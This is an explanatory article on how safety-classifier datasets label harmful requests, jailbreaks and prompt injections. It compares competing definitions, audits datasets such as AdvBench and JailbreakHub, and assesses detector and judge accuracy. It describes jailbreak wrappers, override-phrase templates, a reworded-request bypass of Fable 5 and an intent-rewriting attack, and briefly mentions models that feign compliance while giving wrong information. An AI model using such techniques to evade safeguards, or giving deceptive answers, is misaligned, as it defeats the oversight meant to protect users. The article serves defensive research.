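# Harmful requests and jailbreaks in the labels of safety classifiers

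## Intent, content and technique in a single prompt

Safety classifiers are machine-learning models that screen the text going into or coming out of another AI model. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents use them in addition to training the underlying large language model (LLM) to refuse dangerous requests. A safety classifier learns from a dataset of example prompts, each with a label such as "benign", "unsafe", "malicious" or "jailbreak". A prompt can get a label other than "benign" because its author wants something harmful, because the text contains harmful or forbidden material, or because the wording is a way of getting past safeguards. When a dataset uses one label for all three, readers can't tell from the label which of them apply to a given prompt.

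Engineers also call such a model a guardrail classifier or a detector. It scores a prompt or a response, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks or logs the text. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes smaller AI systems that monitor exchanges with the company's model Claude Fable 5 for dangerous cybersecurity work. A request that triggers them goes to a less capable model instead.

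A label is the answer that a person, or another model, has recorded for an example, and training pushes the classifier to reproduce it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, treat a detector as a function that maps every possible prompt to 0 (benign) or 1 (malicious). The examples with label 1 make up the positive class. Two rates then describe how well the detector does:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

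false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

A true positive is a positive example that the detector flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a negative example that it flags. Piet and colleagues report a recall of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their dataset holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. On collections of that size, those rates would mean about 12 false negatives and 20 false positives.

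Lowering a classifier's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so an operator has to choose a trade-off between them. Anthropic set the Fable 5 classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. But neither rate is very informative until someone has decided which requests belong in the positive class.

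### Three properties of a prompt and one of the response

Suppose a user types, "Write a false rumour about my colleague that will get her fired." The prompt has harmful intent because the user wants to cause harm. It has no harmful content in the strict sense, because the rumour does not exist yet and would appear only in the response. The user also makes no attempt to get around the model's safeguards, so the prompt is a plain harmful request with no jailbreak technique.

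A user could put the same sentence inside a wrapper, a paragraph that tells the model to drop its earlier instructions and play a character bound by no rules. The intent would be the same, but the prompt would now have a technique. If the user then replaced the request inside the wrapper with "Write a farewell note for my colleague, who is retiring", the prompt would still have the technique but no harmful intent. It would be an adversarial benign prompt, which has the form of a jailbreak but asks for nothing bad. Without the wrapper, asking for the farewell note is an ordinary office request.

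A fifth prompt shows content on its own. A forum moderator pastes in a thread full of abuse about a named person and asks whether it breaks the forum's rules. The prompt contains harmful material, but the moderator wants to deal with it.

| Prompt | Harmful intent | Harmful content | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour request, plain | yes | no | no |
| Rumour request in the wrapper | yes | no | yes |
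| Farewell note in the wrapper | no | no | yes |
| Farewell note, plain | no | no | no |
| Abusive thread pasted for moderation | no | yes | no |

The terms "intent" and "content" follow *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, in which Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on AI security at Cisco, label the two separately over a whole conversation. They give an example similar to the moderator's prompt, in which a user asks a chatbot to summarise a public thread that turns out to coordinate abuse. Intent, content and technique can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and the ones missing from the table are easy to construct. For instance, a harasser who pastes in a half-written rumour and asks for a sharper version supplies both intent and content.

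Intent is harder to label than content or technique because annotators have to infer it from the text, which sometimes contains too little evidence. The moderator and one of the abusers could paste the same thread with the same question. Anthropic faces this problem with penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company says that legitimate requests differ from criminal ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a label on the prompt alone cannot reliably record.

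Success is a different kind of property, since it belongs to the response. It depends on the model as well as on the prompt. The wrapped rumour request may get a rumour out of one model and a refusal out of another, and the first model may start refusing after its developer retrains it. A label that records success needs the name of a model and a date beside it. It also needs a comparison, because if the model would have written the rumour on plain request, the wrapper achieved nothing. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, therefore builds its jailbreak benchmark on a standard set of prompts that models are supposed to refuse. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, the paper that introduces that benchmark, turn the comparison into a number:

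resilience gap = share of safe responses to the plain prompts − share of safe responses to the same prompts under attack

If a system answers safely 95% of the time without the attacks and 80% of the time with them, the gap is 15 percentage points. This measure depends only on the system's responses, not on what the user wanted.

### Template and payload

The wrapper in the example works with any request inside it. Piet and colleagues write a malicious prompt as e | p, an exploit e joined to a payload p. The exploit is the reusable template, and the payload is the specific request inserted into it. Many jailbreaks circulate as templates. Piet and colleagues drew on JailbreakChat, a website active from 2023 to 2024 where people uploaded templates and voted on whether they worked. On one day in June 2023, the most popular template was a long role-play text ending in a placeholder that a user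 only had to replace with a question.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text brings out prohibited answers to many different requests, and non-universal if it works for only one or a few prompts. Piet and colleagues left out jailbreaks written for a single payload, arguing that attackers have less reason to write jailbreaks they cannot reuse or share.

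Not every technique can be split into template and payload. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that swap words for synonyms or encode the request. These techniques transform the payload, which is closer to t(p) than to e | p, so no separate stretch of text can be called the template.

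Where the split does work, labellers still have to decide how to treat an empty template, which has a technique but contains no harmful material and asks for nothing in particular. Piet and colleagues added payloads to the templates that lacked them (and relabelled by hand the prompts they took from online forums). *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for a detector it gives away, instead uses an empty template as its example: a one-line instruction to ignore previous instructions, followed by an unfilled slot for an unsafe action. The detector gives it the maximum score, 1.000.

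### Evading safety rules or overriding instructions

Goel and colleagues define a "jailbreak" as user input that aims to get round safety constraints and elicit behaviour the system would otherwise withhold. Maple and colleagues keep this definition for the benchmark's next version. Under it, the input must be intended to evade safety constraints, and the behaviour it seeks must be restricted. The wrapped rumour request meets both conditions, but the wrapped farewell note meets at most the first, since no safety rule prevents the system from writing a farewell note.

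The definition is narrower than the one it builds on, which comes from a draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. The draft defines jailbreaking as getting a system to do something its developers did not intend, which would include persuading a customer-service bot to write poetry.

Other definitions are based on attempts to override instructions, regardless of harm. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's model card for the smaller version of the detector, defines a prompt as "malicious" if it explicitly tries to override instructions the model has already received. The label doesn't depend on whether the prompt is harmful or likely to work. The wrapped farewell note and the wrapped rumour request are therefore both malicious, while the plain rumour request is benign.

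This lets annotators usually identify an override from the text without guessing at anyone's purpose. But people often override instructions, including their own. *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, a small detector project, reports that its first version flagged an attack with high confidence when a user asked it to forget an earlier question about Python and help with JavaScript instead. It attributes the error to public training datasets, which contained almost no examples of users overriding their own earlier messages. Meta's wording covers attempts to supersede "developer or user instructions", so on a literal reading the Python user's request is malicious too, which Meta presumably did not intend.

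The two definitions also differ on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user input. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the page for an earlier version of the detector, gives a request to ignore previous instructions and display the system prompt as its example of a jailbreak. Anthropic excludes such requests from its scheme for grading jailbreaks. It publishes its system prompts and sees no security risk in a user extracting them.

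### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection usually means text that tries to replace the instructions a developer or user gave a model. Goel and colleagues regard it as the general mechanism, in which the text may come from the user, a web page, a document or a tool's output, and may try to change the model's task, context or policy. They treat a jailbreak as the special case in which a user writes the text to try to change the model's safety policy.

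The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to this way of talking in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison had coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program joins a stranger's input to its own trusted code and runs the result. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the two definitions from Willison's post. Prompt injection attacks an application, and it works because the application joins untrusted input to a prompt that its developer wrote. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless it involves joining trusted and untrusted text.

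In January 2024, Willison complained that the US standards agency NIST misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) reports having always classified it the same way, then changing position after a conversation on the social network X. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, that conversation involved Willison, Riley Goodside and Kai Greshake.

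The two accounts agree about more cases than the argument suggests. If one of the abusers in the moderator's thread has added a line telling any AI that reads it to declare the thread harmless, the line is prompt injection under both accounts, and the moderator isn't jailbreaking anything. The accounts differ on the wrapped rumour request when a user types it straight into a model that has no developer's prompt. Goel and colleagues count it as a jailbreak and therefore also a prompt injection. Willison counts it only as a jailbreak, because there was no trusted text to join it to. They disagree about whether "injection" refers to what the text is meant to do or how it reaches the model.

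Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters most to people who build applications. The security company HiddenLayer draws a similar one. It says jailbreaks bring out behaviour that is never acceptable, such as extreme hate speech, while an injection may cause an action that is harmless in most applications and damaging in one. Forwarding an email, for example, is an action that no list of forbidden topics would catch. How the text reached the model is a poor guide for labelling, because a dataset usually stores the prompt as a bare string without recording who wrote which part. HiddenLayer adds that people confuse the two terms in datasets as well as in casual speech, and that some datasets count requests for toxic or politically biased text as attacks even when they use no attack technique.

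### Success as the test

A third family of definitions identifies jailbreaks by their effect on a model. Piet and colleagues built a second detector, called active monitoring, that takes this approach. It separates the suspected template from its payload, combines the template with several other questions already known to be harmful, and sends each combination to an LLM. If the LLM gives harmful answers to these other questions, the template counts as a jailbreak. Changing the questions is meant to avoid blaming the template for a harmful payload, a mistake that they say response-based detectors often make. At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while their conventional detector missed 0.2%. However, active monitoring caught some new kinds of attack that the conventional detector missed.

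A definition based on results also needs a threshold for success. In a test Anthropic reported in February 2025, 183 people spent two months trying to jailbreak a model protected by the company's classifiers, for a reward of up to $15,000. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it alone drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Willison was disappointed by this threshold because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap.

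In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic took the model offline until the controls ended. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report. According to her account, which Willison quotes, the model first refused when the researchers asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because defenders need the model to fix code.

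The request overrides no instruction, so it is benign under Meta's definition. Under the MLCommons definition, the answer depends on what the researchers intended when they reworded it. Judged by results, the attempt appears to have succeeded, because the model did something close to what it had just refused, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could produce the same output. Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak, meaning one that enters the safety margin but goes no further. That description seems about right, though a dataset with a single "jailbreak" column can't record it.

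### The same prompts under each definition

The next table applies the three definitions to the example prompts, the empty template, and the user who changed the subject from Python to JavaScript. It uses the test behind active monitoring to determine success.

| Prompt | Evasion of safety rules | Override of instructions | Successful elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour request, plain | no | no | no |
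| Rumour request in the wrapper | yes | yes | if the model writes it |
| Farewell note in the wrapper | doubtful | yes | no |
| Farewell note, plain | no | no | no |
| Abusive thread pasted for moderation | no | no | no |
| Wrapper with an empty slot | doubtful | yes | not until someone fills it |
| User drops own earlier question | no | yes, read literally | no |

The plain rumour request is not a jailbreak under any of the three definitions. Labelling it "jailbreak" in a dataset implies a fourth definition, roughly "anything a model should refuse".

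The same detector scores differently depending on how the positive class is defined. Among the four versions of the office request, a detector that reacts only to the wrapper flags the wrapped rumour request and the wrapped farewell note. If the positive class is "override", its recall is 100% and its false positive rate is zero. If the positive class is "evasion", which excludes the wrapped farewell note, recall is still 100% but the false positive rate is one in three. If the positive class is "harmful intent", both rates are 50%, which is no better than chance.

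Now suppose the positive class includes everything that anyone might call bad: both rumour requests and the wrapped farewell note. The wrapper detector catches two of the three with no false alarms. So does a detector that ignores wrappers and flags only prompts that mention a false rumour. Their scores are identical, but only the second detector blocks the plain rumour request.

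## What public datasets count as a jailbreak

Developers who build or test a detector usually start with a public dataset, and so adopt its creators' decision about what belongs in the positive class. Some of these datasets are lists of harmful requests, while others contain prompts copied from internet forums or entries from hacking contests. Their creators often didn't have detectors in mind, so a label such as "jailbreak" may describe where a prompt came from better than it describes the prompt itself.

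### Lists of harmful requests

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues released AdvBench together with an automated attack on language models. Other researchers often reuse its list of 520 "harmful behaviors", which are short instructions to help with things like identity theft or breaking into a government database. *MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zou's team wrote 50 of the requests by hand and had an uncensored language model generate the rest, showing it five examples at a time. The requests are in the positive class because they were produced to be harmful. They are plain requests that did not need a jailbreak technique to qualify.

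HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, is similar in this respect. Its standard part holds 200 requests that researchers use to compare attack methods. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) points out that HarmBench's creators later published finished attack prompts too, in a separate download.

Plain requests are the right material for testing attacks. A safe model refuses them, and the tester then checks whether a technique changes the answer. They are the wrong material for teaching a detector what a jailbreak looks like, but people have used them for that as well. Cornacchia and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, did so in 2024 for MoJE, a cheap detector based on word counts. Its positive examples came from four sources:

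| Source | Prompts | What they contain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench behaviours | 512 | plain harmful requests | jailbreak |
| The same behaviours with a suffix | 512 | harmful requests plus text from an optimisation program | jailbreak |
| Gandalf, a game | 1,000 | attempts to get a secret password | jailbreak |
| Forum prompts | 666 | jailbreaks that people shared online | jailbreak |

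Cornacchia and colleagues count 512 behaviours, while other researchers count 520. The same requests appear twice, once plain and once with an attack attached, and both versions are labelled "jailbreak". About a fifth of all the examples with that label contain no attack.

MoJE trains a separate small classifier for each source to tell that source's prompts apart from benign ones. The classifier for the plain AdvBench requests can only learn what harmful subjects look like, because those requests use no jailbreak technique. On the test data, the combined detector had a recall of 90%, and 97% of the prompts it flagged were labelled positive. These results are good, but they don't distinguish recognising an attack from recognising a harmful subject.

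Another experiment in *MoJE* shows what happens when the definitions differ. Cornacchia and colleagues ran several detectors on AART and AttaQ, which they call jailbreak datasets, and on the positive part of a third set, XSTest:

| Detector | AART | AttaQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoJE, original version | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft's jailbreak detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
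| Llama Guard, Meta's hazard classifier | 84% | 85% | 78% |

Detectors built for attacks caught almost none of the prompts, while Llama Guard, which looks for categories of harm, caught about four in five. The prompts are probably mostly plain harmful requests. If so, Microsoft's 0% is the correct result for a detector of jailbreak techniques, although it appears as a failure in the table. Training extra classifiers on these three sets raised MoJE's recall to 94%, 60% and 47%, but it also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that MoJE flagged from zero to 9%.

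### Prompts from forums

JailbreakHub more plausibly contains jailbreaks. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected its prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from platforms where people share prompts, such as Reddit, Discord and FlowGPT. Only a minority of them count as jailbreaks. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, 666 of the 6,387 prompts in an early release did.

Piet and colleagues wanted to train a detector on this collection and found that they couldn't trust the labels. Many of the jailbreaks had no payload, and many others worked for only one purpose. The creators of JailbreakHub, it turned out, had not designed it for detection. Piet and colleagues took 3,219 prompts from its jailbreak class, removed duplicates, and worked through the remaining 2,674 in three steps:

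| Step | Prompts | Universal, no payload | Universal, with payload | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for single-purpose role play | 1,036 | 0 | 0 | 1,036 |
| Search for phrases common in universal jailbreaks, then a check by hand | 318 | 223 | 0 | 95 |
| Labelling by hand | 1,320 | 643 | 72 | 605 |
| Total | 2,674 | 866 | 72 | 1,736 |

For the labelling by hand they used six categories:

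1. universal jailbreaks with no payload
2. universal jailbreaks with a payload
3. jailbreaks for one specific use, such as a particular role play
4. toxic or harmful payloads with no jailbreak
5. benign or borderline prompts
6. metadata, meaning prompts that contain instructions for the person using them

Piet and colleagues kept only prompts in the first two categories. These total 938, or 35% of the deduplicated prompts, although they report a final total of 900.

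The 35% measures how much of JailbreakHub fits one definition of a jailbreak, so it doesn't show that the other 65% of prompts are mislabeled. A long story that gets a model to write explicit scenes uses a technique, and it may well be a jailbreak under the MLCommons definition. Piet and colleagues dropped such prompts because nobody can insert another request into them. However, no definition based on technique would include benign prompts or harmful payloads without a jailbreak.

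Of the 938 JailbreakHub prompts that survived, 92% were templates with no harmful request in them. "Jailbreak" in JailbreakHub therefore often refers to a wrapper that does not yet ask for anything harmful, while in AdvBench it refers to a harmful request with no wrapper. Piet and colleagues added payloads from other datasets and from JailbreakHub's own list of forbidden questions. They used each question only once so that a detector could not do well by memorising common phrases.

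JailbreakHub's negative examples also had a problem: they came from the same forums, where people mostly discuss role play and world-building, so they don't resemble typical chatbot prompts. Piet and colleagues replaced them with real conversations from the WildChat dataset. These were unfiltered, so the researchers ran the prompts through a language model, read the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer, and found 54 more jailbreaks. This check would have missed any jailbreak that failed against that one model, so some may remain among the 19,650 benign prompts.

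Other datasets have only two labels. One is jailbreak-classification, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its creator, jackhhao, also offers *jailbreak-classifier*, a small language model trained on the dataset to sort prompts into "jailbreaks" and "benign". The creator of such a dataset must put a plain harmful request in one class or the other, or leave it out. Labeling it a jailbreak teaches the detector to react to harmful subjects, but if it is labeled benign, the examples of acceptable use include a harmful request.

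### Injection datasets and contest entries

The same confusion can arise in datasets of prompt injections, even though overriding instructions is different from asking for something harmful. One of the first public ones came from the German software company deepset. Its article *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* defines injections as prompts that trick a model into writing something its provider clearly didn't intend, and gives hate speech as an example. This definition is broad enough to cover most jailbreaks. The dataset has 662 prompts, of which 263 are injections and 399 are legitimate requests. deepset does not explain who labelled them or by what rules.

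HiddenLayer reviewed deepset's dataset and eleven others, and found that most of deepset's injections try to provoke politically biased statements. The legitimate requests are ordinary questions and keyword searches. The two groups differ in subject as well as technique, so a classifier could separate them partly by detecting political language. deepset reports that its detector was 99.1% accurate on test data and made one mistake, which implies a test set of little more than a hundred prompts. The company warns that the detector suits the kind of legitimate prompt it was trained on, and tells users with other needs to replace those prompts with their own.

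Contest data has a different bias. Participants in HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition, wrote more than 600,000 prompts to manipulate three language models. A large share of the prompts try to make the model produce the phrase "I have been PWNED". These prompts try to override the model's instructions, but the phrase is harmless. According to HiddenLayer, the published dataset has no labels that separate attacks from benign or irrelevant entries. A developer who uses the whole dataset as positive examples therefore labels every entry an attack, even if it is benign or irrelevant.

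Mosscap, a similar case, comes from a game that the security company Lakera (2023) made for DEF CON 31, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Lakera's *DEFCON Welcomes Mosscap* describes the game as a spin-off of Gandalf, the password game that supplied 1,000 of MoJE's examples. The dataset has 280,000 rows, also without labels. HiddenLayer found a mixture of malicious and benign messages in it, with many repeats. This is to be expected, since people who play such a game also greet the chatbot or ask how the game works, and every message is recorded.

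HiddenLayer advises against using either contest dataset. Its advice deserves some caution, because the company develops a competing detector and ends its review by recommending independent security firms like itself. It calls its ratings professional opinions. To check them, it sent prompts from four datasets to three language models, about 250 for each combination of model, dataset and label, and counted refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt entries much less often than attacks from two datasets that HiddenLayer rates highly. HiddenLayer thinks this confirms that the contest entries are weak.

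A model has little reason to refuse a request for a harmless phrase, however forceful the attempt to override its instructions, so the low refusal rate mainly shows that the entries contain no harmful requests. HiddenLayer itself notes that refusals are an unreliable guide because the most dangerous attacks get none. Its descriptions of the datasets' contents are more useful than its ratings.

HiddenLayer also doesn't apply definitions strictly in its ratings. It criticizes dataset creators for mixing distinct problems, but its first recommendation is a 5,000-prompt benchmark from the company Qualifire that has "prompt injection" in its name and labels positive examples "jailbreak". HiddenLayer describes these examples as a mixture of injections and role-play jailbreaks.

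### Datasets with separate labels

A dataset creator can avoid most of these problems by adding a label. The Hugging Face user jayavibhav has published one dataset without the extra label and one with it. The first, prompt-injection, has about 327,000 rows, half of them injections and half benign. HiddenLayer notes that "benign" here means free of prompt injections, and that some benign prompts may still provoke toxic answers. The benign half therefore probably includes some plain harmful requests.

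The second, prompt-injection-safety, has 60,000 rows and three labels: 0 for benign prompts, 1 for injections and 2 for direct requests for harmful behaviour. A developer can train on label 1, label 2 or both. The dataset cannot label a prompt as both an injection and a harmful request, although most serious jailbreaks are both. The wrapped rumour request would have to be labelled either 1 or 2.

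ToxicChat consists of about 10,000 prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. Each prompt has two separate yes-or-no labels, one for toxicity and one for jailbreaking, so a plain harmful request is labeled as toxic but not as a jailbreak.

For each attack on a model, JailbreakBench has separate fields for the original request, the full prompt the attacker sent, the model's response, and whether the attack succeeded. Readers can compare the request with the prompt and see what the technique added. The requests come from a list of 100 harmful requests, each with a category of misuse. Chao and colleagues took 18% of them from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the rest themselves. They also wrote a harmless counterpart for each request. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart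 asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

The next table shows how the positive examples in these datasets compare on harm and technique.

| Dataset | Harmful request | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, HarmBench | yes | no |
| JailbreakHub | usually missing | often |
| deepset/prompt-injections | often politically slanted | mixed with subject |
| HackAPrompt | rarely | usually |
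| Mosscap | rarely | in some messages |
| jayavibhav/prompt-injection | not recorded | yes |
| jayavibhav/prompt-injection-safety | label 2 | label 1 |
| ToxicChat | separate label | separate label |
| JailbreakBench attack records | separate field | visible in the full prompt |

### How harmful the requests are

So far, the lists of harmful requests have at least seemed reliable about harm. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, found that many of the requests in such lists are not clearly harmful either. They were testing new attacks and needed requests that models would normally refuse. They sorted the prompts in red-teaming datasets (collections for testing a model's safeguards) into four types:

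| Type | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | how to rob elderly people | refusal |
| Benign | a remedy for high blood pressure | harmless answer |
| Non-obvious harmful | the business models of adult websites | harmful answer |
| Non-triggering | whether giving someone a fake alibi is illegal | harmless answer |

The last two types differ in the response. A non-obvious harmful prompt tends to get past a model's defences and draw harmful content, whereas a model can give a good, harmless answer to a non-triggering prompt. The adult-website example also shows how much the label depends on the annotator, since many people would call that question benign.

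Zhang and colleagues had six language models, including three versions of Llama Guard, score the prompts from 0 to 10 for malice. People reviewed the 4% to 9% of prompts whose scores were inconclusive. The researchers then removed every category in which most prompts looked benign. To check the method, they also labelled the non-obvious prompts by hand. The last two columns of the table below show the share of prompts that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not refuse, with no attack applied, before and after the cleaning.

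| Dataset | Prompts | Removed as benign | Non-obvious | Not refused, before | Not refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 500 | 150 | 7 | 40% | 12% |
| QuestionSet | 390 | 120 | 22 | 43% | 7% |
| JailbreakStudy | 40 | 5 | 3 | 35% | 6% |
| BeaverTails (sample) | 700 | 200 | 23 | 50% | 10% |

In total, they removed 475 of 1,630 prompts, or 29%. The prompts removed from SafeBench were those in its categories for legal opinions, financial advice and health consultations. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, flagged 2% of the health questions and none of the legal and financial ones, compared with 92% of the prompts in most other categories.

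Such questions probably entered the datasets through usage policies. QuestionSet is the list of forbidden questions from JailbreakHub, and Piet and colleagues explain that its thirteen scenarios come from OpenAI's usage policy. A company may have good reasons to restrict medical advice even though someone who asks about blood pressure does not want to harm anyone. "Forbidden" in these datasets can therefore mean that a policy mentions the subject, a third meaning besides harmful intent and attack technique.

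The "not refused" figures fall partly because Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that models considered harmless and rewrote another 285, many of them to make the malice more explicit. The figures from before these changes are more informative. GPT-4.1 answered between a third and a half of the supposedly harmful prompts without any attack, so an attack that did nothing would have scored just as well. A fifth dataset, MaliciousEducator, didn't have this problem, since all the models refused all 50 of its prompts.

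### Trigger words and intent

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, make nearly the opposite complaint about AdvBench and HarmBench, that the requests are too obviously harmful. They argue that real attackers hide their purpose and word their prompts carefully. These datasets, in contrast, are full of what they call triggering cues, which are words and phrases such as "steal" or "without getting caught" that show bad intent. If models refuse because of these cues, a high refusal rate may be weak evidence of how they would respond to the same intent in calmer language.

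They first measured repetition with a numerical similarity score between pairs of requests, where 1 would mean an exact match. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench is nearly identical to another entry. At 0.85, only about 11% of its requests are unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has fewer duplicates than AdvBench, but its 16% is still higher than the 3.5% in a matching sample. A model that refuses one version of a repeated request will probably refuse the others, so the same success counts several times.

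After removing duplicates, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request so that the trigger words disappeared but the intent remained. They then gave the original and rewritten versions to ten models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Claude Sonnet 4 took its place for StrongREJECT, another list of harmful requests). GPT-5.1 also judged the answers. For the rewritten prompts, an answer counted as a success for the attacker only if it was both unsafe and practical with respect to the original aim. The average success rates were:

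| Dataset | Requests | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

When the researchers let GPT-5.1 retry the requests that had failed, success rates reached 90% to 100% for every model. The test did not include the newest models of late 2026, whose rates may well be different.

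The rise is too large and too consistent to be an accident of one dataset or one company's models. It is less certain how much of the rise comes from the trigger words, because the rewriting changes more than the vocabulary. Golchin and Wetter themselves offer their procedure as a jailbreak technique, so the experiment can be read as comparing plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, which would be expected to succeed more often. A test that changed only the trigger words would measure their effect more cleanly. Another limitation is that one model did both the rewriting and the judging, although Golchin and Wetter compared its verdicts with those of human raters. Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and so has an interest in the shortcomings of free datasets.

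Their criticism also assumes that the requests are meant to represent attacks. AdvBench is clearly a poor description of what attackers type. But a list of payloads needs requests that a model refuses in their plain form, and blunt wording helps with that, which is why Zhang and colleagues rewrote prompts to be more explicit. The two audits disagree about wording because they assess the datasets for different uses, but the duplicates are a defect for both uses.

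Trigger words are a more serious problem for someone training a detector. If "steal" and "hack" appear mostly in positive examples, a classifier can score well just by detecting those words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports evidence of this in linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the most predictive words lowered the score from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes then usually rated a malicious prompt as safer than a benign one.

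### Labels that record success

Some datasets skip the question of what the prompt is like and record whether it worked. Chao and colleagues define the task of jailbreaking in this way:

find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = true

Here G is a harmful goal, LLM(P) is the model's response to the prompt, and JUDGE determines whether the response fulfils the goal. The formula does not require P to contain a technique, so a plain harmful request satisfies the definition if the model answers it. In Golchin and Wetter's tests, Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 36% of the HarmBench requests in their original wording, and GPT-4o to 0.5%. By the formula, dozens of these requests would be jailbreaks for Grok 4 and only one for GPT-4o, even though both models received the same text.

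The result also depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompt-response pairs. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules from the AdvBench team | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
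| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

A dataset that labeled responses with the text-matching rules would count as jailbreaks nearly two thirds of the responses that the experts considered harmless. Llama Guard, by contrast, misses most of the successful jailbreaks.

Even a good judge may only check whether a response looks harmful. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) also check whether it would work. Their method, SEAV, splits a response into steps, checks each step against web search results, and checks that the steps are in a workable order. A language model then scores the response from 0 to 1 on how far someone could follow it to achieve the harmful aim, and a score above 0.25 counts as a successful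 jailbreak. They applied SEAV to multi-step responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Dataset | Labelled successes | Still successes under SEAV | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |

Most of the rejected responses contained false claims or faulty procedures. The samples are small, and Wu and colleagues say that the rejections are disagreements with the original labels that no one has independently resolved. The original labels may be correct if they are meant to record only that the model complied with the request.

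SEAV also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 answers in which models appeared to comply but deliberately gave wrong information, and it accepted 42.2% of them as successful jailbreaks. The best of five other methods accepted 57.1%, and StrongREJECT's method accepted 95.5%. With a different language model as the judge and a different search service, SEAV's figure fell to 18.2%. SEAV can also accept instructions that are too vague to use, because it mainly checks what is in the answer and can overlook what is missing.

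For some requests, the correctness of the answer is the wrong test of a jailbreak. If a model willingly writes faulty instructions for a chemical weapon, SEAV counts the jailbreak as failed, although Wu and colleagues agree that the model should have refused.

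## What detectors are told to flag and what they flag

A detector's documentation usually includes a short definition of what it is meant to flag. But the detector's behavior depends on its training examples, and many public datasets mix harmful requests with jailbreaks. A detector may therefore flag prompts that its definition excludes, and a benchmark with a different definition may count those flags as correct. Someone choosing a detector needs separate figures for plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

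### The two versions of Prompt Guard

The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, from July 2024, sorts text into three classes. "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning. "Injection" covers commands that seem out of place, or instructions directed at an LLM. Meta gives the example of a line asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Any other text is "benign", including a harmful request that contains no jailbreak or injection.

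Meta suggested that developers screen user messages only for jailbreaks. The injection label makes little sense for these messages, because users are supposed to give a chatbot instructions, and even "Write a farewell note for my colleague" is an instruction directed at an LLM. Developers can screen web pages and documents for both jailbreaks and injections, because the people who write them rarely have a reason to address a model.

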